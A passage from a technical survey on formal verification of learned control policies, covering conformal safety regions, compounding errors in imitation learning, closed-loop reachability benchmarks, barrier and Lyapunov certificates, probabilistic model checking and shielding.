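|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 57% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated until stable | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97% | 7.1% | 97% |

With two vehicles, calibrating only once made the regions far too large, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, four times as many positions fell outside the regions as intended. Recalibration alone narrowly missed the target with three vehicles, and the regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer. The version that also retrained the predictor did best.

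Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, record how people behave, and compute the conformal radius q for the current policy. Before changing the policy, they add an allowance for how far the change could move the pedestrian. Let κ be a limit on how many metres the pedestrian's path can move for each metre of change in the radius. The next radius must then satisfy:

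r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r_old|

If q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest solution is (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ). If the old radius is 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres. The car can shrink its safety margin a little each round without relying on data that its new behaviour has made invalid.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, this method met its target of 90% coverage in every round, and the radius settled at about 0.78 metres. Recalibrating each round without the allowance made coverage fall to nearly zero in the early rounds before it recovered. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres, and coverage collapsed. In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, no method led to collisions. However, the other five quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training and hardly changed their behaviour, so this simulation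 barely tested the allowance.

The method's weak point is κ, the pedestrian's sensitivity to the car's motion. In the simulation the pedestrian follows a smooth formula, so a small change in the car's motion causes a small change in the pedestrian's. Real people also make yes-or-no decisions. If a slightly slower car makes someone cross instead of wait, a few seconds later that person is several metres from where they would have been, and a realistic κ could be too large for the method to work. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the conformal region robust to several possible shifts, including changes in traffic density, visibility and interactions between agents.

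Worst-case sets don't have this problem, because they already contain every reaction that physical limits and traffic rules allow. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, make the sets smaller by accounting for how road users influence each other. A planner can also combine sets with forecasts. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a language model selects a car's manoeuvres, uses predicted trajectories mainly to capture how others will interact with the car, and set-based predictions to check that the chosen manoeuvre is safe. A wrong forecast may then make the ride slower or less smooth, but it can't cause a collision as long as other road users follow the assumed rules.

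## Why is a model that acts harder to guarantee than one that classifies?

Suppose engineers have proved that, for every input, a car's controller brakes at 6 m/s² whenever the gap to the obstacle ahead is under 10 metres. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s can still crash, because stopping from that speed takes 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres. If it starts braking 10 metres away, it hits the obstacle at almost 17 m/s.

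There is no mistake in the proof. It concerns this rule:

always (gap < 10 → braking = 6)

A check of the network alone can establish the rule, because a rule that holds for every input also holds at every step of every run. What the passengers care about is a different property:

always (gap > 0)

This one depends on how the car's speed and position change over several seconds, and the network contains no information about that.

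The collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft have the same problem. Researchers check, for example, that the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft actually stay apart. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, their search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

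Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the altitudes were converging, most batches of 1.5 million contained none. Bak and Tran proved safety only under restricted conditions, and only for a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. One proof covers an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and another covers a single pair of fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. At 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system.

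### The proof needs a model of the environment

To prove that a run is safe, a verifier needs to know what each action does. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, describe a system by its possible starting states, its policy π, and a function E that lists the states that may follow each state and action:

aₜ = π(sₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ∈ E(sₜ, aₜ)

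E gives a set of possible next states because the policy doesn't control everything. The wind may change, or a pilot may respond slowly. If the actual next state isn't in that set, the proof no longer applies.

One test case was a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. After some kinds of advice, the pilot may choose any acceleration between a quarter and a third of gravity, but the model allows only the two extremes and the midpoint, so a proof doesn't cover a pilot who picks any other value. The model also has to consist of linear pieces. Engineers can approximate curved motion this way as closely as they like, but the proof covers only the approximation unless they add the remaining error to the model.

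In one encounter, the aircraft was descending towards an intruder, 25 seconds before the two would lose horizontal separation. Akintunde and colleagues checked whether their altitudes would differ by more than 100 feet after k seconds. With three possible accelerations each second, there are 3ᵏ possible sequences after k seconds. With eight parallel processes, the check took 0.6 seconds for k = 1, 11 seconds for k = 3 and 797 seconds for k = 6, where the tool had 729 separate problems to solve. For k = 25 it would have about 847 billion.

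### A policy chooses its own inputs

A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next picture, but a policy's mistakes change what it observes next. If it steers slightly too far to the left, its next observation comes from further left. Its mistakes can therefore take it to places where nobody has measured its accuracy. Similarly, a change in how a car drives could invalidate old data about pedestrians.

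Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the expert's recorded actions as labels and trains the policy like a classifier. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the states that the expert visits, T the number of steps, and J the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

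J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy visits the states the expert would visit. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the mistake, the policy may face situations that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case every remaining step has a cost of 1. The expected extra cost is then at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which equals T²ε because the error rates average to ε.

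With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra cost can be as high as 10. A classifier with the same error rate would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 unrelated pictures. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

Their own method, DAgger, collects data where the policy actually goes:

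1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error that any single policy achieves on all the states collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u = 3, the term uTε in the example is 0.3 instead of 10. On a wide road, an expert can correct a steering mistake within a few steps, so u is small. On a cliff edge, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T, and the term then grows quadratically with T again. DAgger also needs an expert who will answer questions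 about many unusual situations, and a safe place for a half-trained policy to make mistakes.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra train the policy with log loss, a standard objective that rewards giving high probability to the expert's actions. If the expert is deterministic, its policy is among the |Π| candidates, and the learner uses the same policy at every step, then the extra cost with n demonstrations is at most of the order of T·log|Π|/n. One departure from the expert may still spoil a whole run, but longer runs no longer make a departure more likely, because longer demonstrations also contain more information. If the expert acts partly at random, the extra cost can again grow quadratically with T unless mistakes are recoverable.

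This argument requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is realistic for pressing a button but not for setting a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error in operation can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. The theorem covers every training method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

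A model that acts is harder to guarantee because demonstrations don't show how the system would respond to corrections the expert never made. Two systems can fit the same data, yet a correction that steadies one may destabilise the other. If a wrong correction makes a deviation grow by 10% per step, an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes 1.4 metres after 100 steps. In one simulation, a controller that did nothing ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

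The theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues concerns the worst case, and they also found ways to avoid the problem, such as committing to several actions at a time or using demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. When Foster and colleagues trained imitators for a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, longer runs didn't hurt performance.

Language models can also fail because of their own earlier mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects errors, a task of T steps succeeds with probability pᵀ. At 99% per step, the chance of success drops below half after 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed that p itself can fall during a task. They asked models to keep a running total and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the more mistakes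 the models made later. Models that reason before they answer didn't have this weakness.

To recover, an agent must also notice that something has gone wrong. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they often left out steps when no error message prompted them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) addresses this by recording what an agent has done and independently auditing each change to the record.

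### Hidden facts, memory and other agents

The angle of a pole balanced on a cart doesn't reveal which way the pole is falling. In the version of this task in Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, the agent sees the cart's position and the pole's angle but no speeds. It has to work out the motion from earlier observations, so its network carries a memory h from one step to the next:

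(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ)

With memory, the same observation o can lead to different actions, so a precondition on the observation alone doesn't determine the output. A verifier also has to consider every memory that some past run could have produced. Memory doesn't always help, either. If a child standing behind a parked van has never been in view, the car's observations are the same as on an empty street.

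Other agents also make guarantees harder, because each agent is part of the others' environment. If a proof assumes particular policies for the other agents, it no longer applies once one of them is retrained. Allowing them any behavior avoids this problem, but often little can be proved from such weak assumptions.

Suppose two delivery robots each wait whenever something is within two metres. Either robot works well among people, who walk past it, but if the two meet in a corridor, both wait forever. Analysing each robot separately would not reveal this, so the verifier has to treat them as one system. Hosseini and colleagues verified groups of two and four simulated agents this way. Each agent had five possible moves, which gives 25 joint moves for two agents and 625 for four. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and they checked no more than nine.

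### Caution cannot satisfy liveness

The robots in the corridor never collide, so they satisfy every safety property about collisions. They violate a liveness property, that each robot eventually gets past. A designer can often make a policy safer by making it do less, for example by braking earlier or waiting longer, but to satisfy a liveness property, the policy has to take actions that eventually achieve the goal.

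It may also need some cooperation from the environment. No policy can guarantee that a car arrives if the only road stays closed, so a realistic property includes a condition:

(eventually the road opens and stays open) → (eventually the car arrives)

Proving such properties takes different methods from proving safety. Hosseini and colleagues prove "eventually" by showing that every run reaches the goal within some fixed number of steps. To disprove it, they look for a run that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, without having reached the goal, because such a run could repeat forever. A proof of "always" instead requires an inductive invariant, which is a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that no run can leave.

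Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that one cart-pole policy, with two layers of 16 units, keeps the pole nearly upright forever. The proof took less than 12 seconds for each of four limits on the angle. A policy with one layer of 16 units violated all four limits. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the tool ran out of time on two of the four, after almost three hours each. All these results are for a simplified cart, whose motion they approximated with linear pieces.

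### What no algorithm can decide

Given enough time, a verifier can always determine whether a single ReLU network satisfies a property. But when the network acts repeatedly without a time limit, Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it eventually reaches a given kind of state.

The proof turns a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into an agent and its environment. The environment's state stores the machine's internal state, the symbol it is reading, and two real numbers that encode the tape to the left and right of that symbol. For example, if the symbols to the left are 2, 1 and 0, starting with the nearest, the number could be 0.210. Moving left removes the 2, which can be done by multiplying the number by 10 and subtracting 2. A function made of linear pieces like this one can reproduce every step of the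 machine. The system then reaches the state "accept" exactly when the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts.

The result holds even when the environment is fully predictable, and regardless of whether the policy or the environment does the computing. But the proof relies on numbers with unlimited digits. A real computer has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would settle the question in principle, although four 32-bit numbers already have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations.

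A time limit makes the problem decidable again. Akintunde and colleagues defined a bounded temporal logic whose formulas can combine and nest the operators "in every run, after k steps" and "in some run, after k steps". Checking these formulas is in coNExpTime, the class of problems where a computer can check evidence for a "no" answer in exponential time. It is also PSpace-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

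The special case of staying safe for k steps is only co-NP-complete, the same class as checking a single network once. A counterexample is one starting state and one run of k steps, which is quick to check. In practice, the computation required still rises steeply with k, because the verifier needs a copy of the network for every step. For a network with 300 ReLUs, checking 20 steps involves 6,000 ReLUs.

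Hosseini and colleagues extended both results to several agents with memory, where properties with a time limit remain decidable but those without one are undecidable in general. Memory can cause undecidability even without an environment, as Bollig shows for recurrent networks, which pass a memory from step to step. Every sound tool for unlimited runs will therefore sometimes fail to give an answer, though a proof for a particular system is still possible, as the cart-pole policy shows.

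### What a check of single steps can still show

Some useful properties of a policy need no model of the environment. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, checked three kinds of policy that had learned to manage network traffic by reinforcement learning. Their properties compare the policy's choices for two similar inputs:

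for every x in X and every allowed shift s: |π(x + s) − π(x)| < d

This is the robustness version. The monotonicity version changes only chosen inputs, in one direction, and forbids only large changes of the action in the wrong direction. Earlier checks of such policies fixed x at one point, but here x can be any point in a region X. A proof therefore covers every decision in every run, as long as the inputs stay in X.

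Two of the policies choose from a short list of options. For these, Zangooei and colleagues listed every forbidden pair of choices and used verifiers to check whether any two allowed inputs could produce one of those pairs. They let inputs shift by up to 0.01. The table gives one property for each policy.

| Policy | What it chooses | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | one of six video bitrates | faster downloads never lower the bitrate by three or more levels | most cases settled on the middle 60–80% of each input's range, many unsettled on the full range |
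| CMARS | radio capacity for a group of users, on a 30-level scale | a worse signal never cuts the allocation by 16 or more units | false: 104 of 105 forbidden pairs are impossible, but one can occur |
| Aurora | how much to change the sending rate | lower latency never turns a clear increase into a clear decrease | proved on the middle 70% of each range, false on the full range |

The percentages in the table overstate the coverage. Aurora has nine inputs, and the middle 70% of each input's range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all possible combinations. Ordinary traffic may well stay within that 4%, but someone has to check that it does. All three of Aurora's properties were true in this region and false outside it.

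For Pensieve, some cases that the verifiers had proved at one stage of training became false after more training. A network with 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward as one with 103,000, and the verifiers left about 45% fewer cases unsettled for the smaller network. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has good reason to try the smaller network first.

Like the constant bearing estimate, a policy that never changes its action passes all these checks, so they are useful only for a policy that already performs well. Zangooei and colleagues found their most striking counterexample in a CMARS policy in a nearly idle network. When its inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.001, its allocation jumped from 3 units to 29. Measurement noise or an attacker could cause such a jump. The check can't show whether the policy would return to 3 units a moment later or keep swinging between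 the two, because that depends on how the traffic responds.

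## How is a policy verified together with its environment?

With a model of how the environment responds to each action, engineers can try to prove properties of whole runs. They can compute, step by step, every state the system could reach, or they can find a function over states whose behaviour in a single step rules out every unsafe run. If the environment is partly random, they usually try to prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

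### Following every run at once

Reachability analysis begins with the set of all possible starting states and repeats two calculations. It first propagates bounds through the network to find limits on the actions the policy could choose in that set. It then uses bounds on the dynamics to compute a new set, which contains every state those actions could lead to by the next decision. Most controllers hold each action until their next decision, so the sets also have to cover the time in between. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

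Each step over-estimates the set of possible states, starting from the previous step's over-estimate. Suppose the next state is x′ = x + u and the network computes u = −0.5x. If x lies in [−1, 1], then u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two ranges puts x′ in [−1.5, 1.5]. But substituting for u gives x′ = 0.5x, so the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The computed range is too wide because adding the ranges allows x = 1 with u = 0.5, although the network outputs −0.5 when x = 1. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58 and the true range is about ±0.001.

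The remedy is to track how the action depends on the state, which CROWN does with its straight lines. If they bound u to within 0.01 of −0.5x, then x′ is within 0.01 of 0.5x, and the computed range shrinks towards ±0.02. The tool CROWN-Reach combines such lines with polynomials that approximate the motion, while CORA uses sets with curved boundaries. Splitting the starting set also helps, because straight lines fit a network better over a small region.

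This kind of computation can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard test, which checks whether the newest set of reachable states lies inside the previous one. If it does, no later step can reach a new state. Since the general problem is undecidable, some safe systems will never pass such a test.

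### The closed-loop competition of 2026

In ARCH-COMP 2026, four tools for verifying closed-loop systems, meaning a controller together with its environment, were run on 12 benchmarks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the controllers had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. By comparison, Ladner and colleagues describe a competition for verifying networks on their own that included one with 138 million parameters. The closed-loop tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach was two to four times faster on several of them.

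The table gives the results of three tools on three benchmarks. The fourth tool, immrax, handles only controllers that react continuously.

| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | no result listed | not proved |

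In the cruise control benchmark, a car drives at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons. It reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance and the relative speed, and chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The property is:

for 5 seconds: distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 · speed

At 30 metres per second, the required distance is 52 metres. All four tools proved the property. The fastest, immrax, took 0.12 seconds on its continuous version.

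The 5-second limit makes this property easy to satisfy, and a controller can do so without braking at all. Starting from the smallest gap, a car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind the car ahead after 5 seconds. If the car ahead kept braking, the following car would break the rule within another two seconds.

The quadrotor must rise to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stabilise there within a 5-second run. Its starting position and velocity may each be off by up to 0.4 in every direction. CROWN-Reach split this starting set into 1,024 pieces, which helps explain why it took about a hundred times as long as CORA. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was cut to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

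Docking has the fewest state variables of the three and nearly linear motion, yet no tool solved it. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit, but the set CORA computes "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property, whose speed and distance both involve square roots. The narrow margin probably matters too. In the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving the range of starting velocities, which cuts the highest starting speed to about half the limit.

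Frequent decisions also make verification harder. A cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 500 decisions in a 10-second run, and each one can add to the over-estimate. CORA verified that benchmark only after shrinking every starting range to 40% of its original width.

Whether a policy meets its specification can also depend on details of the environment model. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The same controller fails the specification in immrax's version, where it acts continuously. In an aircraft benchmark, a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot who is descending towards an intruder at 22.5 feet per second. The aircraft stay apart if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always picks the worst one.

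When a proof fails, the engineer may want to repair the controller. Blocking the last action before the violation often doesn't help, because a car already going too fast will crash whatever it does next. Retraining may fix one failure and cause another. Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. When a computed set touches an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action with a provably safe continuation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and tries again. Once it finds one, it changes the action only in the affected cells and resumes verification. The method has repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, docking and a simulated car, but the search can also end without an answer.

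### Barrier certificates and k-induction

A barrier certificate proves safety without following any runs. It is a function B that gives every state a number and meets three conditions, for some thresholds γ ≤ δ < η:

B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state x
B(x) ≥ η for every unsafe state x
if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x′) ≤ δ for every state x′ that can follow x

A run starts at or below δ, and by the third condition it can never get above δ. Every unsafe state lies above δ, so no run reaches one.

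Suppose a system follows x′ = 0.8x + 0.1u, where a network chooses u between −1 and 1. If |x| ≤ 1, then |x′| ≤ 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. So B(x) = |x| is a barrier certificate with γ = δ = 1, and a run that starts within [−1, 1] never leaves that interval. The proof uses only the bound on u, so it holds whatever the network's size or weights, as long as something such as a final tanh layer keeps its output between −1 and 1.

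This works because the system is stable by itself and the network has little influence on it. With x′ = 1.2x + 0.5u, the state grows by 20% per step unless the network pushes back. To keep x from exceeding 1, the network π must satisfy:

for every x from 0 to 1: π(x) ≤ 2 − 2.4x

For example, at x = 1 the network must output −0.4 or less. A mirror-image condition covers negative x. An ordinary verifier can check both conditions on a single copy of the network, and no errors build up from step to step.

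*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) cites the standard theorem that a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate. If the system is safe, one can define B as 0 on every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. This B meets all three conditions, but writing it down requires already knowing the reachable states. The practical problem is to find a certificate simple enough to check.

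Sometimes a limit holds in every run but can't be proved from one state at a time. Suppose each value of x is half the value two steps earlier. Knowing that the current value is at most 1 doesn't limit the next one, which depends on the value before the current one. But if two successive values are at most 1, so is the next, and so are all the values after it. This is k-induction with k = 2. In general, the third condition becomes "if B ≤ δ in k successive states, then B ≤ δ in the next one", and the first condition must hold for the first k states of every run. With a larger k, the verifier can prove more but has to analyse k steps together.

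### Certificates for reaching a goal

A Lyapunov function is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. In the first example, V(x) = |x| is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1 after one step, so it decreases whenever |x| > 0.5. Every run therefore moves towards the range from −0.5 to 0.5, whatever the network does. A proof that a run arrives within a limited time requires V to fall by at least a fixed amount ε per step, because otherwise the decreases could keep shrinking. If the goal is |x| ≤ 0.6, V falls by at least 0.02 per step outside it, so a run that starts at 1 arrives within 20 steps.

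*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas in a "reach-while-avoid" certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. The number is low at the start of a run, high on unsafe states, and never below some minimum, and it falls by at least ε per step until the run reaches the goal. A run therefore reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe state.

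Mandal and colleagues used such certificates on the docking problem, with one network as the controller and another as V. Training penalised both networks wherever a sampled state broke one of the conditions. The verifier Marabou then checked the conditions for all states in a bounded region. Any counterexamples were added to the training data with extra weight, and the cycle repeated until Marabou found none. The certificates proved that the spacecraft docks and obeys a piecewise linear speed limit slightly stricter than the original.

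This doesn't settle the competition's docking benchmark, which uses a different controller. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a report on a US space research programme, calls the docking proofs state of the art but says they also show that current methods are limited to small sets of observations and actions and fairly simple dynamics.

Mandal and colleagues also tried k-induction on docking. Their first controller had two layers of 256 neurons, and it sometimes steered steadily away from a target about 0.7 metres away before turning round. They cut the layers to 20 neurons and changed the reward to encourage direct paths. They then proved that from any state within 25 metres in each direction and at up to 0.2 metres per second, one of two things happens after some number of steps k:

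|x| + |y| has fallen by more than ε, or |vₓ| + |v_y| has fallen by more than ε

Here x and y give the position, and vₓ and v_y give the velocity. Speed can't fall forever, so the distance to the target has to shrink at some point. The proof required 71 subregions, with k between 1 and 12, and the slowest subregion took over an hour. The proof shows only that the spacecraft eventually moves towards the target. Mandal and colleagues did not prove that it keeps getting closer, which they left for future work. The argument also assumes that the spacecraft stays in the region they checked.

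### Checking trained certificates with ordinary tools

Tools for verifying single networks can check certificate conditions because these conditions concern single steps. Ladner and colleagues describe two benchmarks of this kind. The first, cersyve, contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task comes with one barrier-style certificate from after initial training and another from after fine-tuning. The benchmark merges the certificate, the policy, the dynamics and the safety limits into one network, so verification becomes an ordinary query with two output conditions: the certificate must respect the safety limits, and no step may leave the certified set. The query covers the whole bounded state space, whereas a robustness check covers only the area around one image.

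The second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, pairs a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor with a Lyapunov function V. The verifier has to prove stability on rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The quadrotor's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the benchmark replaces them with a small ReLU network trained to imitate the motion. As with other approximations of motion, a proof that uses this network does not by itself cover the original equations.

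Both benchmarks have few state variables, and the work of covering a state space usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller state later. Road traffic is often monotone, since adding cars to a road now doesn't leave fewer cars on it a minute later. If the certificate is also monotone, its highest value after one step from a box of states comes from the box's top corner, so one simulator query covers the whole box.

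One method can certify a monotone system without its equations, but someone has to know beforehand that the system is monotone. Any state larger than an unsafe one must also be unsafe. The method has been used to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Other systems can be embedded in larger monotone ones, though a certificate for the larger system may be harder to find.

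### When the environment is random

A worst-case proof treats a gust of wind that comes once a century the same as one that comes every minute. If the disturbances have no upper limit, as with normally distributed noise, a worst-case proof may not exist, but engineers can still try to show that a violation is unlikely.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. As a safety certificate, it is a function V with three properties:

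V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
the expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) for every safe state x

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is then at most V(x₀). If every run stops as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of V over all runs never rises above V(x₀). Each unsafe run contributes at least 1 to that average and no run contributes less than 0, so the share of unsafe runs can't exceed V(x₀).

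Imagine a robot d steps from the edge of a platform. At each move it goes one step towards the edge with probability 1/3 and one step away with probability 2/3. Let V = 2⁻ᵈ, which equals 1 at the edge. Its expected value after a move is:

(1/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ + (2/3) · 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵈ

A robot that starts ten steps from the edge falls with probability at most 1/1,024, however long it keeps moving. No worst-case proof of safety is possible, because ten unlucky moves in a row would take it over the edge.

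A similar certificate can show that a run reaches a goal. If V is never negative and falls by at least ε on average at every step outside the goal, the run reaches the goal with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. When V is a network, the verifier has to bound an average over all random outcomes, which is harder than bounding a single next value. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) cites 2023 work by Žikelić and others that learned certified policies for continuous systems with random disturbances.

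Vinzent and colleagues study systems with finitely many states, where probabilistic model checking applies. A model checker computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state. Unsafe states get the value 1, and every other state gets the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities. If the environment can also make choices that have no known probabilities, the model checker assumes the worst one. It repeats the calculation until the values settle. This is straightforward for a few million states, but Vinzent and colleagues' tasks have too many states to list.

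The algorithm therefore groups states by whether they meet conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, and computes the risk for the groups. The result can be too high but never too low, so if it is below the chosen limit, the policy is safe. If it is above the limit, the algorithm looks for a real violation, which is a set of bad runs whose combined probability is above the limit. Some of the runs it finds may need actions that the policy never chooses, or the runs may all be possible but not from the same starting state. In either case, the algorithm adds conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together, and tries again.

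Vinzent and colleagues tested this on policies for stacking blocks, solving a sliding puzzle and transporting packages. The policies had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The algorithm finished 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In ten of these, it showed that the risk was above about 95%. The lowest risk in a finished case was between 17% and 19%, which took about two hours to establish. For several other policies, the algorithm could only narrow the risk to between 10% and 100%. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved only one case between them.

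### Estimating the risk from simulated runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a violation by running the system many times. Let p be the true failure rate and p̂ the share of failures in n independent runs. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01 when ε = 0.01. This gives n ≥ ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the policy or the number of state variables. For large policies, this is often the only one of these methods that engineers can use.

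Estimates from simulated runs have limits that the proofs don't have. Each run has to end, so the estimate covers a fixed length of time. The starting states and disturbances have to come from the distribution that matters in practice. If a pilot or an opponent can choose what to do, the simulated choices may not include the worst ones. Engineers often search for failures instead of sampling at random, which finds more of them. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, stress that a search that finds no failures provides no guarantee.

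Estimating the rate of rare failures takes many runs. An error of 0.01 is far too large if the acceptable failure rate is one in a million, and making the error a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many runs. If no run fails, a simpler calculation is better. About 4,600 runs without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Bak and Tran reported about 17 near collisions in 1.5 million encounters between aircraft at the same altitude. At that rate, a test of 26,500 encounters would find no near collisions about three times in four.

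## Can a safeguard around an unverified policy supply the guarantee?

If a policy is too large to verify, engineers can put a smaller component between it and the world and verify that instead. One such component, called a shield, replaces the policy's action whenever that action could lead to a violation. The proof then concerns only the shield and a model of the environment, so the policy can be any network.

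### Computing the safe region

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. A policy opens and closes the inlet valve, and it must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out at all times. The policy has to learn which water levels save energy. The shield only has to keep the level within its limits, and engineers build it in three steps:

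1. Build a small model of the environment. Here a state consists of the water level, the valve setting and the time since the setting last changed. The model lists every level that could come next.
2. Compute the safe region, which contains the states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does. Start with all states that aren't violations. Remove each state where every action could lead outside the set, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
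3. In each state, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the safe region.

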